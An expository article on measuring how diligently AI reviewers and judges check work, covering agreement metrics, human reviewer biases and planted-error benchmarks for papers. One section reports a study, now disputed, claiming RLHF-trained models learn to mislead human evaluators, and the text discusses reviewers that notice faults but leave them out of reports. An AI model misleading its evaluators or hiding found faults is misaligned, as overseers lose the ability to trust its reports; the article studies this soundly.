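# Measuring the diligence of language-model reviewers beyond agreement with humans

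## What AI reviewers do and what diligence means

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built around one, that examines a piece of work and reports faults, a score or a verdict. The work may be a scientific paper, a change to a computer program, a chatbot's answer or another AI reviewer's report. Human reviewing is slow and expensive, and the amount of work to review keeps growing, partly because language models now write so much of it. Researchers usually assess an AI reviewer by how often its verdicts match those of people. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the work at all, because a language model can produce a plausible verdict without checking anything.

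### Judges, reward models and reviewers that write comments

Much of the research concerns judges, meaning AI reviewers whose output is a score, a preference between answers or a pass/fail verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of setting one up. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, say out of 10. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution to compare the answer against. These formats can give inconsistent results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the lower-scored answer in a pairwise comparison.

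A reward model is trained to score answers, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, explains that a reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Mistakes in these scores have wider effects than mistakes on a leaderboard, because the model in training learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers also use judges to rank models against each other and to filter machine-written training data, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

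The same survey separates judges by what they can look at. An ordinary judge receives a fixed text and decides from that alone. An "agentic" judge first runs the code, opens the file or looks up the cited source, then bases its verdict on what it finds. If a coding agent's log records that the agent repaired a file, a judge that has only the log cannot tell whether the file works.

AI reviewers also review scientific papers and code at scale, mostly by writing comments. AAAI, a large annual AI research conference, attached one labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for 2026 (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the company's own AI reviewer had completed more than 60 million reviews by March 2026 and accounted for more than one in five code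 reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. More than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request (a proposed change to a program).

Some teams have gone further and let certain changes through on automated review alone. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model reviews every proposed change to the coding tool Claude Code before a person looks at it. According to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, changes that a classifier rates as low risk, such as documentation or features for internal use, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews and security checks. Tests and staged releases remain as safeguards in case the AI reviewer misses a problem.

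### Ability, diligence and leniency

Suppose the abstract of a paper on a disease screening test claims that the test catches 92% of cases, but the results table gives 82%. Three AI reviewers each give the paper 7 out of 10 and recommend acceptance.

One reviewer cannot detect the mismatch between the abstract and the table. Perhaps the table was extracted from the PDF as a jumble of digits, or the model fails to identify the two figures as measurements of the same thing. Even when asked directly whether the abstract agrees with the table, it answers yes.

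Another reviewer would have answered that question correctly if asked, but it never compared the two figures. Its review praises the test's strong performance based on the abstract.

The remaining reviewer did compare them. Its working notes record the discrepancy, and the paper gets its 7 anyway.

Reviewers with the same low rate of caught errors may lack ability, lack diligence or be too lenient. *Ability* is whether a reviewer can find a fault when told to look for it. *Diligence* is doing the checks that a verdict requires and reporting what they show. *Leniency* is a tendency to pass work or score it highly whatever its quality. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists "excessive leniency" among known worries about AI reviewers. These problems need different remedies. A reviewer that cannot read tables needs a better model or a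 better PDF converter. One that never compares the figures may need only an instruction to do so, or a procedure that forces the comparison. If a reviewer notices faults but disregards them, the way its findings turn into scores needs to change, and more computing time for the search would not help.

Leniency and a lack of diligence are harder to separate than the example suggests. Diligence includes honest reporting, so a reviewer that finds the mismatch but leaves it out of the review is lenient and also lacks diligence. A reviewer that reports the mismatch in full and still gives a 7 is only lenient, and an editor who reads the review has enough information to overrule the score. A harsh reviewer is not necessarily diligent, since one that rejects every paper will reject the one with the mismatched figures without checking anything.

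Being able to solve a problem also does not establish that a model can find the fault in somebody else's solution. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could solve when asked separately but judged incorrectly when grading other models' answers. Failure to check may not fully explain the error, because when the researchers instructed the judge to solve each problem before grading, in many cases it still made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. A test of a reviewer's ability therefore has to ask it to find faults in other people's solutions.

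What counts as diligent also depends on what the reviewer is able to check. A judge that cannot run a program can still be diligent if it reports that it could not check whether the program runs. If it instead returns "the code works", it has skipped the check that this verdict requires, even if its guess is correct.

When a review system combines several models, its published comments may not include everything the models found. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the cheapest tier of GitHub's reviewer sends each change to four AI reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them flag the same issue. A bug that only one reviewer spots can therefore be left out, and the programmer can't tell from the review whether every model missed it or the vote discarded it. Finding out requires the record of what each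 reviewer did.

### Measuring agreement

Human agreement is how often an AI reviewer's verdicts match those of human raters. The simplest version is percentage agreement, which Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define as the share of items on which the two give the same result:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{items on which judge and human give the same verdict}}{\text{all items}}$$

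Two raters will agree fairly often by chance. If a human rater passes 90 answers out of 100 and fails 10, a judge that passes all 100 without reading them will agree with the human on 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. In the example, the human passes 0.9 of the answers and the judge passes all of them, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

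When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on nearly every answer. Suppose a human and a judge each fail 2 answers out of 100. If they have one of those failures in common, they agree on 98 answers and kappa is about 0.49. If they have none in common, they agree on 96 and kappa is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, calls this the prevalence paradox: chance agreement is already close to 1, so a few disagreements on rare cases pull kappa down. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. For anyone who wants bad answers caught, a kappa near zero is a fairer summary of the second case than 96% agreement, because the judge and the human did not agree on a single bad answer.

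For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. A judge that scores every item two points higher than the humans do correlates perfectly with them, so correlation does not detect this kind of leniency. Partly for reasons like this, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first step and then computes kappa between the judge and each of three human annotators.

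### Measuring what a reviewer catches

All of these figures compare one opinion with another. Measuring whether a reviewer catches faults requires ground truth, the correct verdict on an item, established independently of the reviewer under test. One way to get ground truth is to use a planted error, a fault that a researcher deliberately adds to a work to see whether the reviewer reports it. The same work without the planted error is the clean copy.

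The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of known faults that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and a reported fault that isn't real is a false alarm. If a program contains ten known bugs and the reviewer reports eight bugs, six of them known and two false alarms, its detection rate is 60% and its precision is 75%. An evaluation needs both figures, because a reviewer can raise its detection rate by reporting everything as a fault. Evaluators can count false alarms by giving the reviewer clean copies.

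The list of known faults in real work is rarely complete, and even a reasonable list takes a lot of effort to build. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes how GitHub built its benchmark for code reviewers. It gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates and assessed the rest against a common rubric. A reviewer may still report a real bug that is missing from the list, which a strict count would treat as a false alarm. ReviewBench therefore includes a further set of figures in which an AI judge decides whether the extra findings are valid. This is sensible, but it makes the measurement depend on the diligence of another AI reviewer.

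The terms "accuracy", "precision" and "recall" can mislead in this literature because they may measure only how well a judge agrees with human raters. Li and colleagues define a judge's "accuracy" as the proportion of its judgments that match the human evaluator's, and they note that researchers frequently regard human annotations as "ground truth". Gu and colleagues describe studies that compute precision and recall by treating human labels as the correct answers.

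### How agreement became the usual test

The habit began for a good reason. In 2023 developers wanted to know which chatbots people preferred, and existing benchmarks, mostly questions with short checkable answers, did not measure this. Zheng and colleagues built two sources of human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended two-turn questions. For these, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

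The researchers then asked whether GPT-4 could stand in for the voters. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one from each group being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They called human evaluation the gold standard "for assessing human preferences", and comparing GPT-4 with people was right for their purpose because people are the authority on what they like.

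Later work still judged these systems by their agreement with humans, although by then they were also grading code and checking facts, where an answer can be wrong however many people like it. Gu and colleagues argue that because judges were meant to replace human annotators, their alignment with human judgments is the most important thing to evaluate. The convention has lasted into 2026. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines meta-evaluation as assessing the quality of the evaluator itself, and calls high agreement with human ratings "a key sign of performance". In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares studies on agreement rate, kappa and correlation because studies widely report these measures. *Judge's Verdict* goes furthest. It mixes the judge in with three human raters and tests statistically whether its pattern of agreement falls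 within the normal human range, a procedure the paper likens to a Turing test.

There are signs that evaluation is moving beyond agreement with humans. You et al. still describe human judgment as the long-standing reference standard, but they found that preference-based benchmarks assess evidence-gathering judges unevenly, and they call for dedicated tests of how reliably a judge seeks evidence.

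Evidence of that kind already exists, but it is scattered. Researchers have planted errors in papers, code, proofs and accounts, paired sound and damaged versions of the same work, recorded what reviewers opened or ran, and built benchmarks whose answers do not depend on human opinion. They have also submitted worthless papers to see which ones pass review, checked AI reviewers against errors confirmed after publication, and collected reports from live use.

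## Why agreement with human raters is a weak standard

How often a judge agrees with people depends on how often the judge is right, how often the people are right, and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a human rater gives the correct yes/no verdict with probability $h$ and a judge gives it with probability $j$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a human mistake on an item makes a mistake by the judge no more or less likely. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

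$$P(\text{agree}) = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$$

If human raters are right 80% of the time, a judge that never errs agrees with them on 80% of items. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees on 74%, and a coin toss agrees on 50%. Less accurate raters narrow this range. If they are right only 60% of the time, the perfect judge agrees with them on 60% of items and the coin toss on 50%, a difference that a test on a hundred items could easily miss.

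A researcher who knows $h$ could infer the judge's accuracy from the agreement rate. But measuring $h$ requires ground truth, which the researcher could use to test the judge directly.

Independence is a generous assumption too. When a judge tends to fail on the same items as the raters, its agreement with them goes up. If $w$ is the share of items that both get wrong, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = h + j - 1 + 2w$$

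A judge that copies the raters' verdicts has $j = 0.8$ and $w = 0.2$, which gives an agreement of 1.00, 20 points higher than the score of the judge that never errs. A judge can also be less accurate than the raters and still agree with them more often than the perfect judge does. If it repeats all their mistakes and errs on another 10% of items, it is right 70% of the time and agrees with them 90% of the time.

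### A hundred papers

Suppose 40 out of 100 papers contain a serious flaw. Human reviewers flag 10 of those 40 and no others. Reviewer A, an AI reviewer, flags the same 10. Reviewer B flags 36 of the flawed papers, including those same 10, but also flags 2 sound ones. Reviewer C flags none.

| | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Correct verdicts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 100% | 1.00 | 70% | 25% |
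| Reviewer B | 72% | 0.31 | 94% | 90% |
| Reviewer C | 90% | 0 | 60% | 0% |

Reviewer B disagrees with the human raters on 28 papers and is right about 26 of them. It still has the lowest agreement score, 18 points behind a reviewer that may not have opened any files.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for human error, so it fixes the problem with Reviewer C's score but not the one with Reviewer B's. The humans flag 10% of papers and Reviewer B flags 38%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.38 + 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.596. Reviewer B's actual agreement is 0.72, which gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.31. Many researchers would call a reviewer with that score a poor judge.

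Precision is also misleading if the human labels count as the correct answers. Of Reviewer B's 38 flags, 36 are real (95%), but only 10 match a human flag, so its measured precision is 26%.

### Errors planted for human reviewers

In the example, human reviewers miss three flawed papers in four. Medical journals have measured what their reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 reports they received commented on an average of two of the eight. Smith (1997), the BMJ's editor, reported in *Peer review* that no reviewer spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none.

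The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses they noticed. Hiding the authors' names did seem to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection, although the confidence interval just reaches "no effect". This is a problem for using recommendations to measure checking, because they seem to have changed even though reviewers found no more or fewer weaknesses.

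*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), a larger BMJ trial, tested whether training helps reviewers. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, and told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study. After everyone had reviewed one paper, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop, others received a self-teaching package and a control group got nothing. On the next paper, the workshop group found on average 2.96 of the nine major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, against 2.13 for the control group. About six months later, the researchers no longer found a significant benefit.

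*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up analysis of the same 607 reviewers, reports that before training they caught an average of 2.58 out of nine errors, or 29%. They most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments favoured one group. Courses on clinical trials teach this error very early, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported it. A Cochrane review, which pools evidence from medical studies, concludes that training may improve reviewers' ability to detect errors only slightly.

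One good objection to reading these figures as a detection rate is that a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has no need to look for a fourth. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described such a case in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had reviewed one of the BMJ's doctored papers without knowing that it was an experiment. She listed three fatal flaws, advised that the paper would probably never be publishable and offered a fuller list if the journal wanted one, but the journal never asked for it. Schroter and colleagues also concede that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to recommend rejecting a paper.

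This probably explains part of the shortfall, though I can't tell how much from the published averages. It can't explain the reviewers who found nothing. It also doesn't fit the reviewers who did not recommend rejection, because they found fewer errors than the others even though they had no decision to reject that would give them a reason to stop looking.

The objection also affects how the trials apply to the 100-paper example. Most of the BMJ's reviewers did recommend rejection (76% of the control group on the second paper), because a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice something. If a paper had only one serious flaw, a single reviewer with the 29% detection rate would miss it about seven times in ten, close to the rate in the example.

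Whether Greenhalgh overlooked the other flaws or chose not to list them makes little difference to an AI reviewer's score. A report that lists three of a paper's eight flaws can give good grounds for rejecting the paper, but it is a poor standard for scoring other reviews, because an AI reviewer that reported only the other five flaws would show no agreement with it.

### What sways human raters

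Some errors by human raters lean in a consistent direction, so adding more raters does not average them out, as it would many random errors. Two of the best-documented biases concern length and confidence, both of which language models can easily produce.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of how a review's length affects its rating at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They picked ten reviews and made a padded version of each by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the text of the multiple-choice questions. The padding raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding substance. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale.

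The raters also scored each review on separate criteria, and padding raised "coverage" the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Coverage means whether the review deals with everything it should, which makes it the criterion closest to diligence, yet the padded reviews dealt with exactly the same things as the originals. If a developer asks researchers to rate AI reviews for thoroughness, the scores are likely to partly reflect length.

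Authors are also biased toward reviews that recommend accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated these reviews 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection, after adjusting for length and quality. Two people rating the same review disagreed in 28% to 32% of comparisons, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers.

Confident wording has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid those instructions from the crowdworkers who marked the answers for errors. The researchers also marked a sample of 300 themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for the assertive answers. The exact size of the gap means little today, because the models date from 2023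 and the "expert" labels were the researchers' own, but the raters' habits are less likely to have changed.

The crowdworkers were paying attention. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, and the raters marked these down over 97% of the time. They noticed what a reader can see on the page, but a false statement looks much like a true one until someone looks it up. When a separate group gave each answer a single quality score, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did.

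*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use human feedback, warns that well-known biases in reasoning can lead most or all of the annotators on a task to make the same mistake. High agreement among raters, which researchers often offer as reassurance, can therefore reflect a shared error.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares two small judges with nine human raters on 300 answers written by GPT-2, a very weak early model. One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score three times running for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Tiwari rightly concludes that a judge can be consistent without being reliable. However, the paper uses the nine people as its reference largely because they are consistent with each other, with an average correlation of 0.967.

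In this case I expect the human raters were mostly right. LLaMA-3-8B scored GPT-2's answers 23 points higher out of 100 than they did, and the answers don't merit scores that high. But 40 of the 100 questions were on factual knowledge and mathematics, and for those Tiwari could have compared the judges' scores with the correct answers.

### Judges that learn from human ratings

Training is one of two ways that developers build these biases into AI reviewers. A reward model learns to predict the scores that people give, so if people give higher scores to confident answers, the model learns to do the same. It cannot separate the part of a rating that came from checking the facts from the part that came from the tone.

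A developer who tries several judges and keeps the one that agrees best with the raters will tend to keep one that shares their mistakes, even if no judge saw human ratings during training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, show unusually clearly how selection would go wrong. They wanted an inexpensive automatic stand-in for people who check computer programs. In a pilot, they observed that programmers typically wrote two or three simple tests and stopped, so they had the stand-in approve any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They used the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, as ground truth.

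Wen and colleagues then compared both with the verdicts of human evaluators. The correlation with humans was 0.59 for the two-test checker and 0.49 for the full set of tests. (Two humans had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.) Anyone choosing between the checkers by agreement with humans would have picked the one that ran only two easy tests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to evaluate the outputs under a time limit. After training, human approval was 6 to 14 percentage points higher, but correctness had barely changed. In one of the question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65%.

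Those results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected the problems for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, but I would not rest any argument on the original training results until somebody repeats them with working code. The comparison between the two checkers concerns how people evaluate programs, so it doesn't depend on the claim that training made models more misleading. Some caution is still reasonable because it comes from the same project.

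Hosking and colleagues provide weaker evidence in the same direction. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary, and a difference between a few models could have many causes.

### The case for human judgement

Informed human opinion is still the only standard for some of what a reviewer judges, such as whether a paper's question is interesting, whether its idea is new enough to matter and whether an explanation is elegant. Planting errors in a paper can't test these judgements. Greenhalgh's main complaint about the BMJ experiment was that it treated reviewing as a technical matter of spotting errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement.

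I think this is right, and it is a reason to score the two kinds of question separately. In a single overall rating, an opinion about importance can outweigh a wrong number in a table.

People can also recognise a good review fairly well. Callaham and colleagues (1998) followed 395 reviewers at a medical journal for three and a half years while editors rated each review from 1 to 5. They sent some of these reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and 124 reviewed it. The editors' average rating of a reviewer correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws that reviewer reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

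The same study measured how often a reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's final decision, which is the human version of an agreement rate. This rate was a poor guide to whether the reviewer could find flaws, and Callaham and colleagues advise against substituting it for editors' ratings of the reviews. An editor who reads the whole review evidently learns something that the rate doesn't capture.

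Much also depends on who the raters are and how long they have. In the question-answering task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) were wrong 41% to 43% of the time by that standard, before any of the disputed training. A paper would call both sets of judgments "human labels", but by the formula at the start of this section, a perfect judge would have agreed with the hurried evaluators on fewer than 60% of items.

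Panels also help, depending on how they combine their opinions. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With five raters, it is right about 94% of the time. But a majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each have a 29% chance of noticing a given error, as in the BMJ trial. At least two of them will notice it only 20% of the time. Counting every error that any reviewer reports raises the figure to 64%.

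The real gain would be smaller than that, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors. Pooling also collects every reviewer's false alarms, so someone has to check which reports are real. That is slow, but people are good at narrow questions like this. Schroter and colleagues had pairs of assessors count the planted errors that each review mentioned, and the counts matched very closely (a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). When pairs of editors rated the quality of the same reviews, the reliability was 0.65.

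### Cleaning up human reviews

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to fix human reviews so that they can serve as a reference for judging AI reviewers. It draws on 3,900 papers from two machine-learning conferences, along with the reviews, the authors' replies and the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the discussion. Language models split the reviews into about 135,000 separate opinions and sorted these into 23 categories, such as experiments, writing and the originality of the method.

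On average, a single reviewer commented on 5.1 of the 23 categories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2, or 40%. Full coverage isn't a sensible target because some categories won't apply to every paper, but an AI reviewer judged against so sparse a reference loses points for raising anything the humans left out. Deng and colleagues confirmed that AI comments in categories without human comments received systematically lower scores. Their benchmark therefore scores a category only when a human reviewer commented on it.

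To remove mistaken opinions, the researchers looked for points where reviewers contradicted each other or an author rejected the criticism, then used the meta-review to decide who was right. By this method, 37% of reviews contained at least one opinion that the author disputed and the researchers judged mistaken. Most of these disputes came from misunderstandings or details in the paper that the reviewer had missed.

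I would treat the 37% as a rough figure. PhD students checked a sample of 50 papers and found that this step was right 67% of the time, but only 50% of the time for rejected papers. A meta-review that explains a rejection often doesn't address the disputed point. The check for contradictions between reviewers was more accurate, at 81%, and it found mistaken opinions in 8% of reviews.

The ranking of AI reviewers depended heavily on the choice of reference and scoring method. On ROUGE-L, which measures how far a text's wording overlaps with a reference, CycleReviewer-8B, a small model trained on human reviews, scored 18.8, while GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, scored 12.5. When a judge compared the content of reviews with the cleaned reference, GPT-5.2 scored 3.9 out of 5 for correctness, human reviewers scored 3.55, and CycleReviewer-8B scored 3.4.

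This looks like a real instance of the 100-paper example, though not a close match. ROUGE-L compares wording, so GPT-5.2 may have lost points for its style as much as for raising different issues. The newer scores also have a weakness, because the judge, GPT-5-Mini, is from the same model family as the winner and ranked itself second. "Correctness" here still means matching what humans wrote, after the filter has removed some of their mistakes.

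The coverage figures are more direct evidence that models reproduce patterns in the reviews they learn from. Deng and colleagues divided the number of categories each reviewer addressed by the number that all of a paper's human reviewers addressed together. A single human scored 56%. Four models that other teams had built for reviewing, all of them non-reasoning models (models that answer without working through the problem first), scored 48% to 52%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with no special training as a reviewer, scored 62%, and GPT-5-Mini scored 90%. Addressing a category doesn't prove that the reviewer checked anything in it. Every model in the study occasionally commented on a paper's figures, although the researchers had supplied only the text.

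Removing disputed opinions from the human reviews does not add the errors that every human reviewer missed. If an AI reviewer finds a real error in a category that no human discussed, the benchmark does not score it. If humans did discuss that category, the judge compares the AI reviewer's comment with their comments about other problems, and the comment can lose points because no human raised the same error.

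## Planting known errors in research papers

Planting errors in papers means an AI reviewer can get credit for finding a fault that every human missed. The BMJ's researchers planted errors by hand in a few papers. Since late 2025, several teams have had language models write the errors, which lets them test AI reviewers on hundreds of corrupted papers. The detection rate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the papers, wrote the errors and decided what counts as finding one.

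### Making a corrupted paper

A paper chosen for planting errors should be sound. If it already has a serious flaw, a reviewer may report that flaw instead of the planted one and lose credit for good work. The paper should also be recent, because a model that saw the original during training might recognise an altered sentence from memory. To address both problems, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark, *FLAWS*, from papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that first appeared online after January of that year.

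Web access raises a similar problem because a search can find the original paper, and comparing it with the altered version would expose every edit. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserts contradictions into papers, argues that an online search can't directly reveal an artificial error, but this comparison would reveal it indirectly.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in five stages in 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from genomics to computational complexity.

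1. Extract. A program scans the paper's LaTeX source (the marked-up text behind the PDF) for places where an error could go. Each place allows only certain kinds of error. An equation can get a "surface" error, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript. A proof can get a circular argument, and a paragraph about an experiment can get a reversed cause and effect.

2. Generate. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, picks some of these places and writes the replacement text. One of the paper's examples starts from a true theorem: a function that is continuous on a compact set is bounded. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) Dropping the words "on a compact set" makes the theorem false, since the function f(x) = x is continuous everywhere and grows without limit. The model also has to explain how a careful reader could detect the error from the paper alone.

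3. Validate. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap with another edit or break the LaTeX. This removed only 93 of 3,670.

4. Verify. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees the original text, the altered text and up to five related passages from elsewhere in the paper. It answers four questions. Is the new text well formed? Does the paper contain something definite to judge it against? Does the edit contradict that evidence? Is the edit merely cosmetic, or so small that it looks like a typo? An edit survives only if the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. The altered theorem passes if a later step in the paper relies on the condition that the edit removed.

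5. Inject. A program writes the surviving edits into the source, starting from the end of the paper so that a change in length doesn't shift the positions of the edits still to come.

This produced 3,365 errors, with a median of 46 per paper. One of the researchers examined 40 of them, ten of each main type, and judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Some of the bad ones were botched edits. In one, the model replaced only part of a number and left "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶" on the page, which a reviewer could flag as garbled without understanding the science.

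If the sample is representative, a reviewer that flagged every valid error and nothing else would score 82.5%. With a sample of only 40, the true share of valid errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Even at the top of that range, a reviewer's misses on this benchmark would include some items it was right to ignore.

Other teams' checks gave very different results. Human annotators judged 110 of 118 sampled errors in *FLAWS* to be valid. For *Not Search, But Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ten domain experts to check 3,500 candidate errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted in good papers or extracted from public reviews of rejected ones. The experts rejected 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800. Nguyen and colleagues audited errors that had already passed their filters, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the experts' rejections are a good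 reason to check a model's first drafts before using them.

### Deciding whether a review found the error

AI reviewers write free text, so scoring them requires deciding whether a comment refers to the planted error. Nguyen and colleagues do this in two steps. They first compare the altered text with the passage the comment quotes from the paper, and require one to cover at least 75% of the other. A judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation matches the planted error. A rating of 3 or more counts as a detection.

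In a check on 58 errors in maths papers, moving the quotation threshold anywhere between 60% and 90% changed the result by at most one detection. However, requiring a quotation can still cause a correct finding to be rejected. For example, if a researcher changes a number in the abstract and the reviewer reports the mismatch with the results table but quotes only the table, the comment fails the first step.

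Xi and colleagues score the excerpts that a reviewer lists as suspicious, not its explanations. The reviewer gets credit if an excerpt closely matches the wording of a passage affected by the error, or if a judge decides that the two correspond. A model could therefore get credit for flagging a relevant passage even if its reason for doing so was wrong.

They compared this automatic scoring with human decisions about whether a model had found the error. Pairs of machine-learning researchers disagreed on 32 of 285 cases. In the other 253, the automatic scoring gave undeserved credit six times and missed one real detection. That is a good result, but it leaves out the cases that people found hard to judge.

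### What AI reviewers catch

For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims and write errors that would undermine them. After filtering out easy errors, they had 713 papers with one planted error each. They then told five models to look for errors in the PDFs and return up to ten passages, the most serious first.

GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its ten candidates in 39.1% of cases, compared with 19.8% to 35.2% for the other models. Its first candidate was the planted error in 9.0% of cases. An editor who checked only that candidate would usually have missed the planted error, though the candidate might have been a real flaw in the original paper.

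*FLAWS* mainly tests ability, because its prompt told the models to look for errors. Xi and colleagues chose this prompt partly because of an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah with 13 flawed papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws when asked to review a paper as a whole, but did better when asked specifically for errors. We would expect this gap from a reviewer that can check for errors but doesn't do so unprompted.

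*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) planted eight types of error in 220 conference papers, with more than ten valid errors in each. To find some of them, a reader must compare distant sections, such as a claim in the abstract and the experiment meant to support it. In a single pass over a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors, the highest rate of any model tested.

Nguyen and colleagues tested complete review systems as well as bare models. Their best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab (not from OpenAI), which the team also runs as a public tool. It checks a paper one passage at a time against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, it caught 71.6% of the planted errors in a 24-paper subset, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single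 prompt.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Surface errors in equations | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The same model caught more errors when the procedure made it go through every passage. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, the detection rate rose from 31.0% with a single prompt to 55.8%. These models were therefore able to catch at least some of the errors they missed with a single prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence that a low detection rate can reflect a lack of diligence.

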